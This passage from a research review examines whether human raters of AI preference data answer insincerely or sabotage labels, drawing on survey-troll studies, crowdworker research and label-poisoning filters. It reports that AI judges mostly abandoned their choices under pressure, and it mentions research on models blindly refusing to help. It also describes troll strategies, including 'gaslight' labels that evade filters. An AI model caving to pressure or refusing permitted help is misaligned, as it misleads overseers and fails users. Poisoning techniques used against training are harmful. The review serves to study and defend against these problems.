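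Orders can threaten a reader's freedom, but confident statements of fact, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", do not. Nor do instructions the reader asked for, such as "preheat the oven" in a recipe. Hosking and colleagues' how-to guides may have avoided reactance for this reason. Contrarian raters could even improve the data when responses contain flattery, because someone who finds flattery irritating and votes against it on principle offsets some of the votes of raters who enjoy it.

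### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

People can show reactance only if they have a preference and notice when someone interferes with it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had *rejected* and labelled it as their choice.

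Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had preferred an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate."

Some participants probably noticed the swaps and kept quiet. 40% showed some sign of awareness, and nine described the trick afterwards although they had objected to none of their swaps. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that raters are eager to push back, because participants had a good opportunity to contradict the researcher and rarely took it.

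Wu concludes that raters partly construct their preferences in response to how they are asked. The experiment doesn't show that this corrupts much data, because the swap came after the vote, and a company that recorded the original click would still have the right label. The risk is greater where raters review or discuss a choice before it becomes final.

Wu also trained reward models on labels with deliberate errors. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps did fairly little harm, while reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned. The wording of a page or a bossy tone sways raters most easily on close pairs, so their errors may fall on the pairs where errors do the most damage. Wu's software reversed every close pair, though, which raters wouldn't do.

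Replacing people with AI judges would introduce a different weakness, susceptibility to pressure. Wu tested 15 language models as judges and pressured them to abandon their choices. Across the 13 models with a clean test, the median model did so 91% of the time.

### Which answers would lose votes

These experiments suggest that reactance would mainly reduce votes for answers that tell users what to do about something they consider their own business. Examples are orders ("you must stop drinking coffee"), unsolicited moral advice, and refusals that imply the user has a bad motive. Answers with a bossy tone probably lose few votes. Refusals lose many, but mostly because they are unhelpful. Confident statements of fact should lose none, and AI authorship makes no difference when AI wrote both answers.

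Raters who judge other people's conversations should feel less reactance than users do, because the AI isn't telling them what to do. They can still feel reactance on a user's behalf.

Whether the lost votes are a bias depends on what the company wants to learn. If it wants to know how people like a chatbot to talk to them, a vote against a lecture is the information it needs. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, cites research on "blind refusal," in which a model won't help someone get around a rule even if the rule is unjust or absurd. A user who votes against such a refusal may be annoyed but also right that the model should have helped.

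If the company wants to know which answer is safer or more accurate, the same irritation is a bias. Suppose one reply says "You must never take these two painkillers together" and the other doesn't mention the danger. If a rater prefers the second because the first sounds bossy, his label reflects his dislike of the tone, but it also counts against the warning. The company could find out whether he objected to the tone or the warning by showing him the same warning in a friendlier tone. A reward model trained only on the original pair may teach the chatbot to be more polite or to leave out the warning.

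## Surveys: joking, protest and deliberate wrong answers

Survey researchers, like AI companies collecting preference labels, receive answers from people they never meet and have to work out afterwards which answers were sincere. Some respondents lie for fun, some answer to support their political side, and some deliberately fail the questions meant to check on them. Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves or the world rather than compare two texts, but survey researchers have had longer than AI companies to develop ways of detecting insincere answers.

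### Questions that hardly anyone can truthfully answer yes

In one test of online polling, 12% of American adults under 30 claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). The true figure is about zero, so almost every yes was false. Questions like this, called low-incidence screeners, expose false answers that would go unnoticed on a question like "Do you own a dog?", to which many people can truthfully say yes.

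Researchers can't tell from a screener why someone gave a false answer. Bored people who click at random will say yes about half the time, so they could produce the 12% if they made up 24% of respondents. Others may say yes hoping to qualify for another paid survey. Researchers therefore ask about several rare traits and look for people who claim an unlikely number of them.

After a reviewer asked the educational psychologist Joseph Robinson-Cimpian how he knew that the teenagers who claimed to be gay in one of his studies really were, he looked at their other answers. The University of Illinois' *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys* reports that 41% of the respondents who said they were transgender also said they were unusually tall or short.

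Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, applied the idea to a web survey of 11,829 high school students in Wisconsin. He used ten screener questions about traits with no obvious connection to sexual orientation, such as blindness and extreme height. About 2% of students gave three or more rare answers. The share was 1.5% among those who said they were heterosexual and 11.7% among those who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ).

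He then compared the two groups' behavior with and without the students who gave many rare answers. According to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2014), a news release about the paper, including these potential jokers widened the gap in recent cocaine or crack use from 4 percentage points to 12. Removing students with three or more rare answers also cut the gap in frequent suicidal thoughts between LGBQ and heterosexual students by more than two-thirds.

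### How a few jokers create a large gap

A hypothetical survey of 10,000 students shows how few jokers it takes to distort the results. Suppose 400 students are LGBQ, and 6% of them have used cocaine. Another 9,563 are heterosexual, and 2% of them have used it. The remaining 37 are heterosexual students who have never used cocaine but think it's funny to claim that they are gay and use it.

| | Report being LGBQ | Of these, report cocaine use | Report being heterosexual | Of these, report cocaine use | Gap |
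|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the jokers | 400 | 6% | 9,563 | 2% | 4 points |
| With the jokers | 437 | 14% | 9,563 | 2% | 12 points |

The jokers have little effect on the estimate for all students, which rises from 2.2% to 2.5%. They distort the comparison because they all claim to belong to the same small group. They are only 0.4% of the sample but 8.5% of the students who report being LGBQ. If *s* is the jokers' share of a group and *t* is the true rate among its honest members, the reported rate is

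$$(1-s)\,t + s = t + s\,(1-t)$$

The second term is the error, and it is largest when the true rate is low. If 80% of the LGBQ students had truthfully answered yes, the same 37 jokers would have raised the figure by less than 2 points.

Preference labels have the same weakness wherever honest raters nearly all agree. Suppose 1,000 raters compare a safe answer with a dangerous one. Of the 970 honest raters, 2% prefer the dangerous answer, and the 30 contrary raters all vote for it. The dangerous answer gets about 49 votes and loses badly, so the contrary raters hardly affect the result. But they cast about 60% of the votes for it, so a researcher who treated those votes as sincere dissent would be wrong about most of them.

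### Honest people with unusual answers

Screening can also remove honest people. A student who really is very tall, partly blind and a parent would look like a joker. Screening would also miss a joker who tells only one or two lies. Robinson-Cimpian therefore proposed his method as a test of how much a result depends on suspicious respondents, which is safer than assuming the screened sample is accurate.

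His results also don't hold everywhere. Researchers using data from Add Health, a long-running study of American adolescents, found that same-sex attracted youth were no more likely than heterosexual youth to be "jokesters". When they allowed for mischievous answers, five of six known differences between the groups remained, including the one in cocaine use. Only the difference in suicidal thoughts among males attracted to both sexes disappeared.

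After the Wisconsin survey, the same researcher examined federal surveys of high school students and reported many potentially exaggerated or untruthful answers there too, with some questions affected more than others (Cimpian, 2023, *Potentially faulty data spotted in surveys of drug use and other behaviors*). A company would need to test its own raters, because a figure from another project could be far too high or too low.

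### Trolls and conspiracy theories

Adults also joke in surveys. Lopez and Hillygus (2018), in *Why So Serious?*, studied "survey trolls", people who make false claims in surveys, for instance about having rare characteristics. Polls had suggested that many Americans believed Pizzagate, a false story that linked Hillary Clinton to child trafficking at a Washington pizzeria. Hillygus told Undark that she and Lopez had identified as trolls more than half of those who claimed to believe in Pizzagate and other conspiracy theories.

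A research team in Australia and New Zealand asked people whether the Canadian military was secretly breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries, a conspiracy theory the team had invented. In the first study, summarized in Macquarie University's *An army of giant raccoons takes on the trolls*, 10% of 1,044 Australians called this probably or definitely true. Of those who did, 69% also agreed that Satan-worshipping pedophiles had taken over parts of the Australian government and media, compared with 13% of the whole sample.

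Williams, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Do you really believe that?*, repeated the test with 810 New Zealanders and also asked them at the end whether they had been joking, trolling or otherwise insincere earlier in the survey. In an Open Forum article about the survey, *Do 300,000 Kiwis really believe Canada is building an army*, Kerr, Marques and Williams report that 7.2% endorsed the raccoon theory, 8.3% admitted to insincerity, and 13.3% did at least one of the two.

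Those percentages imply that only 2.2% of the sample both endorsed the raccoon claim and admitted joking. About seven in ten of those who endorsed the claim denied having joked, and a similar share of those who admitted joking had not endorsed it. Some of those who endorsed the claim but denied joking may have been continuing the joke, or they may have clicked yes without reading. A company that relied on either test alone would miss many of the people the other flags.

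After everyone who failed either test was removed, the share of participants who endorsed the claim that governments were hiding a link between 5G networks and coronavirus fell from 6.5% to 2.7%, or from roughly 53 people to roughly 19. Some participants had also agreed that the virus was a myth, which is hard to reconcile with 5G spreading it. Nearly three-quarters of those who endorsed both claims showed signs of joking or dishonesty.

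Insincere answers probably aren't the only reason that beliefs in contradictory theories seem to be correlated. van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, point to people who disbelieve both theories. If most people reject both the claim that Princess Diana was murdered and the claim that she faked her death, the two answers will be correlated even if nobody accepts both.

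Trolling had less effect on research into why people believe conspiracy theories. Williams and colleagues found that most of the links they tested between conspiracy belief and other factors, such as paranoia, differed between sincere and insincere respondents. But few respondents were insincere, and Kerr, Marques and Williams write that removing them made little difference to the broader relationships.

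The share of people flagged as insincere varies widely between surveys. *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands* flagged 65 people, or 2.5% of its sample, as mischievous. It cites rates of 21% and 22% from earlier work on conspiracy beliefs, and suggests that its subject and more serious volunteers may account for some of the difference.

| Survey | Sign of possible insincerity | Share of respondents |
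|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin high schools | Three or more rare answers | About 2% |
| Australia | Endorsed the raccoon army | 10% |
| Australia | Admitted random or insincere answers | 13% |
| New Zealand | Endorsed the raccoon army | 7.2% |
| New Zealand | Admitted insincere answers | 8.3% |
| Netherlands | Flagged as mischievous | 2.5% |

In a 2013 poll, 4% of Americans said that lizard people control the Earth. The blogger Scott Alexander then coined the term "Lizardman constant" for the noise and trolling to expect in any survey. According to *Too humble for words*, there is probably no such constant, because trolling depends on who is answering and what they are asked. Republicans, for example, may troll psychologists if they think a survey is designed to make their side look irrational.

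That would be a contrary motive directed at the researcher, similar to the negative-subject role, and it could lead many people to give false answers in the same direction. This is still only a suggestion, because the raccoon studies measured how many people answered insincerely, not how many did so to annoy the researchers. Most trolls may just have found the question funny.

### Answering for one's side

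Other people give false answers to show which side they are on. Political scientists call this expressive responding. Someone who dislikes Barack Obama might tell a pollster that he was born outside the United States even if they don't believe it. They are expressing opposition to Obama, not to the pollster.

Researchers can look for expressive responding by paying people for correct answers. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president, but says it rose to show party loyalty, then gives up the payment. Bullock and colleagues tried this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). Small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions.

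Other experiments found much less expressive answering. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Berinsky tried several ways of discouraging it on questions about whether Obama is a Muslim and whether people in the government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. Hardly anyone changed their answer. The two studies asked about different things, and people may be more sincere about a rumor they have believed for years than about last year's unemployment.

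Many people who give wrong answers aren't showing loyalty or joking. Polls about misinformation mostly capture guesses, according to a summary of Matthew Graham's research from George Washington University, and few people are confident of the false claims they endorse. Graham also reports little evidence of firm belief in falsehoods in *Measuring misperceptions*. This makes the effects of payments harder to interpret, because a person who was only guessing may think harder, or choose "don't know," when offered money.

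Expressive responding is the survey behavior that most resembles targeted opposition. A rater comparing two answers about a president's record can easily tell which one favors his own party and choose it even if the other is more accurate.

A company could pay raters for accuracy on factual comparisons, but not on matters of taste, where nobody knows the right answer. One proposed solution is the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, tested whether it would make people more willing to admit to socially undesirable views. Participants in the truth serum condition admitted to fewer such views than those in the comparison condition, and an interim payment made no significant difference.

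### Failing an attention check on purpose

Survey researchers also check whether people are reading the questions. In one example from *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures* (Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, 2023), respondents must answer "Strongly disagree" to a statement to prove that they are paying attention and are not a computer program. Researchers have usually assumed that anyone who fails such a check wasn't paying attention.

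Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, tested that assumption in two web surveys. In the first, they asked respondents what they thought of attention checks and whether they complied. Most understood why researchers use the checks, but a sizable minority found them controlling or annoying. In the second, they gave respondents different reasons for the check. More people passed when the reason made sense to them.

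Most respondents passed, but 61% of those who failed seem to have done so deliberately. If 50 of 1,000 people failed a check, about 30 would have understood the instruction and ignored it, and about 20 would have failed for other reasons.

This is the closest survey research has come to showing reactance against quality control. People who call a check controlling are describing something like a threat to their freedom, and a good reason for the check can make it feel less arbitrary. But people can also fail a check on purpose for honest reasons. Someone who agrees with a statement may refuse to mark "Strongly disagree" because it would be untrue, or may think the strange instruction is a mistake.

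Silber and colleagues call these failures false positives, because the check was meant to catch inattentive people and these people were attentive. Some of them might be the contrary raters a company is worried about. Others would label every real comparison carefully and only dislike being tested, so dismissing everyone who failed would lose good raters too.

Irritation with a single attention check doesn't seem to affect people's answers in the rest of a survey. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* (Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, 2021) found that people who failed a check were more likely to rush, skip questions and contradict themselves. But in an experiment in the same paper, including a check made people's other answers neither better nor worse. Contractors face checks for much longer than survey respondents do, so this result may not hold for them.

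AI companies often check raters with gold items, which are comparisons with a known correct answer. Gold items look like ordinary work and contain no instruction to click a particular box, so they should provoke less resistance, at least until raters learn to recognize them.

### Bad answers that lean toward yes

If contrary motives were behind most bad survey data, bad answers should lean toward no, disapproval and disagreement. They usually lean the other way.

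*Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. It classified respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, repeatedly gave answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. On sites where people sign themselves up, 4% to 7% of respondents were bogus, compared with 1% in panels that Pew and another organization had recruited from randomly selected home addresses.

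Bogus respondents tended to give positive answers. Among them, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obama's health care law. Some wrote "Great product" in reply to questions unrelated to any product, probably because they assumed every survey was market research. Removing bogus respondents reduced the share who thought the country was headed in the right direction by 2 to 4 percentage points in the self-selected samples.

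This result follows partly from the definition, since Kennedy and colleagues counted approving of everything as a sign of a bogus respondent. But the pattern remained when they excluded those people. Among the remaining respondents who took the survey more than once, 42% had a favorable opinion of Vladimir Putin, compared with about 9% of Americans in high-quality polls.

Kennedy and colleagues also looked for people who gave a negative answer to all seven approval questions. Only 1% of respondents did, and they showed no other signs of giving bad data, so the researchers didn't count them as bogus. This is good evidence that blanket negativity was rare, but weaker evidence that the 1% were sincere. Someone who reads every question and answers no out of spite wouldn't show the other signs, such as taking the survey twice or praising a product that doesn't exist.

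Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing regardless of the question. Hill and Roberts measured it in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* (2023) by showing some people a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, and others its opposite. Suppose 25% agree that he endorsed Trump, but only 12% reject the statement that he did *not*. The 13-point difference comes from the wording.

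Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, found that acquiescence bias depended heavily on the quality of the sample. The bias averaged about 15 points in Hill and Roberts's data and 12 in a new survey on the same platform, but only 5 on a better platform. On the first platform, people who said they had postgraduate degrees seemed especially prone to agree with whatever they read. That pattern disappeared on the better platform, where the researchers could check education against company records.

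Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents created the pattern. Like the jokers in the invented school survey, people who falsely claimed a postgraduate degree were concentrated in a fairly small group. A weaker version of the pattern remained among people who passed every attention check. Pew similarly found that 84% of bogus respondents passed a question that told them to choose "Silver."

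To reduce acquiescence, Cruz and colleagues recommend showing people both versions of a claim and asking which is more likely to be true. Preference comparisons are similar, because raters choose between answers instead of saying yes or no to one. Thumbs-up buttons and single-answer ratings lack this protection. Raters who tend to agree could still affect comparisons if they favor the answer that agrees with the user or the one they think the company wants.

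### From questions about oneself to comparing two texts

Lying about one's height takes no effort, but a rater who wants to pick the worse of two long answers has to read both first. Always picking the worse answer therefore takes as much work as honest rating, and it also requires a grudge. A joker who doesn't want to do that work will probably click at random, which does less harm.

Most comparisons also offer little opportunity for a joke, since voting for the slightly clumsier explanation of photosynthesis isn't funny in the way that claiming to believe in a raccoon army is. Jokers should mainly affect comparisons in which one answer is absurd, rude or shocking, and they might all choose the same one. Their votes would matter mainly on close pairs, such as two dark jokes when one is slightly more offensive.

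Political loyalty should carry over to preference labeling better than joking does, because a rater can often see which side an answer favors after one sentence. Annoyance with quality control should also carry over, though failing a check doesn't mean a rater will sabotage the rest of the job. None of these studies measured either motive in preference labels, so the share of jokers or trolls in a survey can't be used to estimate the share of contrary labels.

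The survey findings apply most directly to raters' reports about themselves. Suppose a company wants to know which medical answers nurses prefer. Of its 1,000 raters, 20 are nurses and another 10 falsely claim to be, because medical tasks pay more. A third of the raters it counts as nurses would then not be nurses. Even if those raters compared every pair of answers honestly, the company would still be wrong about what nurses prefer.

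## Crowdworkers and paid AI raters: motives and conduct

Workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's site for small paid tasks, resemble AI raters more than most survey respondents do. Some of the tasks are surveys, so researchers can check how sincerely the workers answer. Nobody has published a similar check of AI companies' contractors. Most of what we know about them comes from journalists, unions and the contractors themselves.

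### Insincere answers on Mechanical Turk

Ahler, Roush and Sood ran one survey on MTurk in August 2018 and two more in the summer of 2020. To screen workers, they asked about uncommon traits, including gang membership (the worker's own or a close relative's), artificial limbs, poor sight and poor hearing. They also counted it as unusual if a worker claimed to sleep more than ten hours or fewer than four. They flagged workers who gave two or more unusual answers as likely trolls. They also asked everyone how often they gave humorous or insincere answers in surveys.

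| Survey | Responses | Approval rating required | Likely trolls | Admitted insincere answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 2,000 | 95% | 6% | 9% |
| June 2020 | 1,503 | None | 30% | Over 14% |
| July 2020 | 409 | 95% | 21% | Over 14% |

The share of likely trolls more than tripled between the first and last surveys, which are the fairest to compare because they had the same entry requirement. In July 2020, 20% of workers claimed to have an artificial limb.

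The June 2020 survey included an experiment on political bias. Workers read that unemployment had fallen from 5.0% to 4.8% in 2016, and that inflation had fallen by the same amount. Some read that this happened under President Barack Obama, and others that it happened under a Republican Congress. Workers who raised no suspicion rated the fall in unemployment 12.5 points more favorably, on a 100-point scale, when the text linked it to their own party.

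The difference was only 5.3 points among the 579 suspicious workers, who included the likely trolls and people with suspicious internet addresses, such as one that several responses shared. Including these workers made the effect, averaged over unemployment and inflation, 28% smaller than it was among the other workers alone.

Likely trolls therefore behaved in this experiment much like people who answer at random. On average, they didn't praise the economy more when the other party was in charge, which they could have done if they had wanted to defeat the hypothesis.

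### Joking, carelessness and questions without right answers

The screening questions can't fully separate jokers from careless workers. Someone who answers the four yes-or-no trait questions at random has an 11 in 16 chance of claiming at least two of the traits, and so would probably be flagged.

Other answers suggest that joking was part of the problem. In 2018, about 42% of the likely trolls did not say they usually answered sincerely, while only about 7% of the other workers admitted to regular insincerity. But careless workers could have clicked the wrong box on that question too. The suspicious workers took nearly three minutes longer than the rest on average, so most weren't just rushing. They may have been watching television or struggling with English.

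From 2018 to July 2020, admissions of insincerity rose by about 60%, while the share of likely trolls rose by about 250%. Jokers may have become less willing to confess, but carelessness could also explain much of the increase in likely trolls.

Amazon originally designed MTurk for jobs such as identifying patterns in images. An employer can check that work by including some images with known answers, or by seeing how often a worker agrees with others. An opinion about the economy has no correct answer to check against. Workers' approval ratings don't help much, because researchers often approve every survey at once. They do this because each survey costs little and a worker who loses a payment can post a bad review of the researcher.

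Preference labels fall in between. A company can test which of two programs runs, but not which of two condolence messages is kinder.

Experience seems to reduce insincere answering. Among workers in the July 2020 survey who reported more than 1,000 completed tasks, only 3.4% admitted to it. That is encouraging for companies that keep the same raters for months, although insincere workers may leave or get removed early. It would be a mistake to apply the 6% or 21% figure to AI raters, because they usually face closer supervision than workers paid 35 cents to complete a survey.

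### What AI raters complain about

AI raters have more reason for resentment than people who take the occasional survey. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Fowler (2026) describes taking on 20 AI-training contracts for five platforms in eight months and finding them "soul-crushing."

Data workers commonly complain of low and irregular pay. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. The union campaigns for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part, so conditions elsewhere could be better.

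Even high advertised rates can be misleading. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (circe), an engineer at an AI company describes a friend, R, who wrote mathematics problems for the platform Outlier. It advertised $50 an hour, but half of R's tasks were reviews at $25. If the model solved his problem too quickly, he earned nothing for writing it.

Platforms also watch their workers closely. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) covers five complaints that the privacy group noyb filed in October 2026 about identity checks and screen monitoring at Outlier. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator has found wrongdoing. Moneywise cites a Bloomberg report that some contractors at Mercor, a firm that supplies experts to AI companies, also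 complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle."

Work can end without warning or explanation. Outlier deactivated R's account for an alleged violation and told him it couldn't give details. The same essay describes how Mercor dismissed thousands of contractors who earned $21 an hour, then offered to rehire them at $16. Those who accepted had a new reason to retaliate through their ratings and, unlike R, still had the access to do it.

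Many raters don't know whom they are working for or why. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* identifies at least 30 intermediary companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Secrecy can cause resentment, but it also makes it harder to work against the client, because a rater who doesn't know what the client wants can only guess which answer would annoy it. Detailed guidelines often reveal what the client wants, though. In OpenAI's Project Lily, for example, contractors knew they were supposed to make ChatGPT less flattering.

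Finally, raters may be helping to make their own occupations obsolete. In the union's survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed the same of their own. A contractor on an OpenAI project run by the recruitment firm Handshake told Business Insider (2026) that "we all were aware" they were training AI to replace them. The project's list of occupations included commercial pilots, music directors and soil scientists.

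### From grievance to conduct

None of these complaints is evidence of a contrary vote. Many raters are unhappy because they want to do the work well and can't. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that employs people to rate Google's AI products. One rater's time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words per response.

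Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. She imagined a patient sitting in a car, searching for the text she was editing. A rater with that picture in mind is unlikely to choose the more dangerous answer to spite a supervisor. She may still give bad labels because she lacks the time or knowledge to recognize the better answer.

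Most of the interviewed GlobalLogic workers said they avoid language models or block AI summaries, and many discourage friends and family from using them. Distrust could make a rater want the product to fail, but it could also make her stricter about errors. For example, a rater who thinks people will follow a chatbot's medical advice has a good reason to vote against a reply that gives the wrong dose.

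Raters also fight back by organizing. The Nation (2025) describes a letter in which GlobalLogic employees demanded fairer pay and job security. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) covers the Data Labelers Association, which workers formed in Kenya. Silva recounts a January 2026 strike at Covalen, a contractor for Meta in Dublin. Silva also reports that American workers at the data firm Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after they complained and organized.

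Those methods can win something for the workers, whereas a secretly inverted label can't, because the employer doesn't know that anyone is protesting. But open protest is risky. In 2024, a year after Appen's workers won their pay rise, Google announced that it was ending its contract with the firm, saying this would improve efficiency. Silva also cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic fired workers who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. Workers who conclude that complaining is useless or dangerous might turn to hidden forms of resistance, but no published study has followed raters to see whether they do.

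### The one documented case

The only documented case of a paid rater deliberately choosing worse answers appears to be the anonymous contractor who told Cox about sabotaging models. No labels are available to confirm the contractor's confession. There is no public example of a company finding such votes and establishing that they were deliberate.

The contractor's remarks suggest mixed motives. They said they had felt guilty about doing this kind of work at first, and that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." They also said they sometimes chose at random instead of picking the worst answer. If they did each half the time, their labels would agree with an honest rater's on about a quarter of comparisons.

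The lack of other cases is weak evidence that such behavior is rare. Contractors who sabotage their work have good reason to hide it, and many have signed agreements not to discuss their work. A company that discovered sabotage might also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment in front of customers. But journalists have interviewed many angry raters under promises of anonymity, and nearly all talked about pay, pressure and safety.

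### Dismissed for using AI

Shortcuts are better documented than sabotage. The Cox article that contains the confession is mainly about contractors who were removed from OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work. One contractor said people did this "all the time" and that it was the surest way to get removed. Mercor confirmed that it bans language models on its projects and immediately removes anyone it catches using one. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals.

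One dismissed contractor told Cox that they "just needed a little boost." They had found no joy in the work and didn't feel that it contributed to society, but they used AI to get the job done, not to make the model worse.

Such shortcuts can still shift the data. If many contractors ask the same chatbot which answer is better, their labels will reflect its preferences, including any bias toward long or flattering answers, and the company will get far fewer independent human opinions than it paid for. Unlike opposition, this would probably push the labels toward the kind of answer that existing models already give.

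Companies may dismiss more people for using AI than for contrary rating partly because AI use is easier to notice. OpenAI's reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two signs appear only when a contractor writes something, such as a critique of an answer. A choice between two answers looks the same whether a careful rater, a chatbot or a saboteur made it.

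### People who want to corrupt the data

Some people outside the industry openly want to damage AI models. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* covers a movement that hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless by corrupting their training data. This is weak evidence about the motives of contractors, who applied for a job and need the money.

An activist could apply for the same job, but would have to pass the platform's identity checks and do enough acceptable work to keep the account, and could then cast only a few bad votes. Activists don't need an employer's permission to pollute the text that AI companies collect from the web. It is more plausible that someone who already has the job would sabotage ratings after coming to share the activists' views.

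### What a contrary vote costs the rater

Raters have a stronger financial reason to cut corners than to oppose the company. Suppose a project pays $5 per comparison and a careful judgment takes 20 minutes, or $15 an hour. A rater who deliberately chooses the worse answer needs the same 20 minutes and earns the same. If he lets a chatbot choose in five minutes, he can earn $60 an hour as long as there are enough tasks. Raters on an hourly wage earn nothing extra this way, but their work is easier.

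Targeted opposition can also save effort. A rater who always votes against the answer with a safety warning needs only a few seconds to find the warning. Laziness and resentment can both lead to this vote, so even the rater may not be sure which was the reason.

The main risk of contrary voting is losing the work. Many platforms pay workers only if the client approves their submissions. At GlobalLogic, several raters judge the same answers and meet to settle disagreements. A contrary rater would have to defend a choice he doesn't believe in, which should discourage most people. But one worker told Bansal that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers, so a confident saboteur could sometimes pressure another rater into submitting a bad label too.

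The threat of dismissal deters misconduct best when honest workers feel safe. Suppose a contractor has a 10% chance of losing the job next month however carefully he works, and sometimes voting against the company raises it by only one percentage point. Arbitrary removals and sudden layoffs therefore weaken the deterrent, and they also give workers a reason to misbehave.

A contrary rater also gains little. Among hundreds of raters, one person's votes will hardly change the model, as Cox's contractor realized, and they won't save anyone's job from automation. This matters less to someone who enjoys defiance for its own sake.

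One contrarian rater has more influence on a specialist project because few people can do the work. If five soil scientists divide the answers about soil evenly and one deliberately favors bad advice, a fifth of the labels are contrary. That scientist may have a stronger motive than a general rater, since he is training the model in his own profession. But he also has more to lose if the work pays well, and he has spent years learning to care whether advice about soil is right.

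Google told the Guardian that ratings from its suppliers' workers help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. If so, contrary votes from those raters would mislead Google about which system is better but change a model only if Google acted on the mistaken result.

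## Public votes, user feedback and released preference datasets

Members of the public rate chatbots for free, often anonymously, and can leave whenever they like. They risk almost nothing by rating dishonestly, while contractors can lose their jobs for it. If contrary motives distort preference data anywhere, public votes and clicks are a likely place. Some of this data is open to outside researchers, unlike most contractors' labels.

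### Helpers and trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how Meta's chatbots could learn from users when some deliberately give bad feedback. They built a test called SafetyMix from messages that crowdworkers had labeled safe or unsafe. They divided the messages among imaginary users, with about ten messages per user, and made half of these users "trolls" who corrupted the labels. Then they trained a classifier on 200 messages and measured how often it misjudged new ones. Its error rate was 4% with no trolls, compared with 50% for guessing.

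| Type of troll | Behavior | Error with no filter | Error with the best user-based filter | Error without any troll data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips most labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Writes difficult messages and flips most labels | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe | Labels everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Labels everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy | Labels mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
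| Gaslight | Writes subtly unsafe messages and labels them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The simplest filter checks each message separately. It trains a classifier on some of the messages and drops any of the others whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. With standard trolls, this reduced the error rate from 31% to 19%.

Checking each user's whole record worked better. The filter in the table first discards everyone whose labels differ from the predictions too often, then drops suspicious messages from the remaining users. With standard trolls, it removed 83% of the troll data, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data.

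Another filter gives each label a trust score that depends partly on the user's other labels:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g$$

*f*(*x*) is the probability the classifier gives the user's label for message *x*, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other labels, and α sets the relative weight of *f* and *g*. Suppose two people label the same borderline joke as safe, the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.5, and α is 0.5. If the first person's other labels average 0.9 and the second's average 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.4. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep the first label and drop the second.

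Standard trolls come close to uniform inversion. Safe trolls are more like raters who oppose only caution, since they label every harmless message correctly and every harmful one incorrectly. None of the six filtering methods helped against the gaslight trolls. Five raised the error rate, to between 28% and 38%, and the sixth left it unchanged. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because nobody had labeled such messages correctly, so the classifier had no correct labels for them to learn from. The same problem could arise in preference data if only contrary raters judged a certain kind of answer.

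These filters also treat a user who keeps disagreeing with the classifier as unreliable. That works in SafetyMix, where the correct labels are known, but on a contested question a sincere dissenter would get the same low trust score as a troll.

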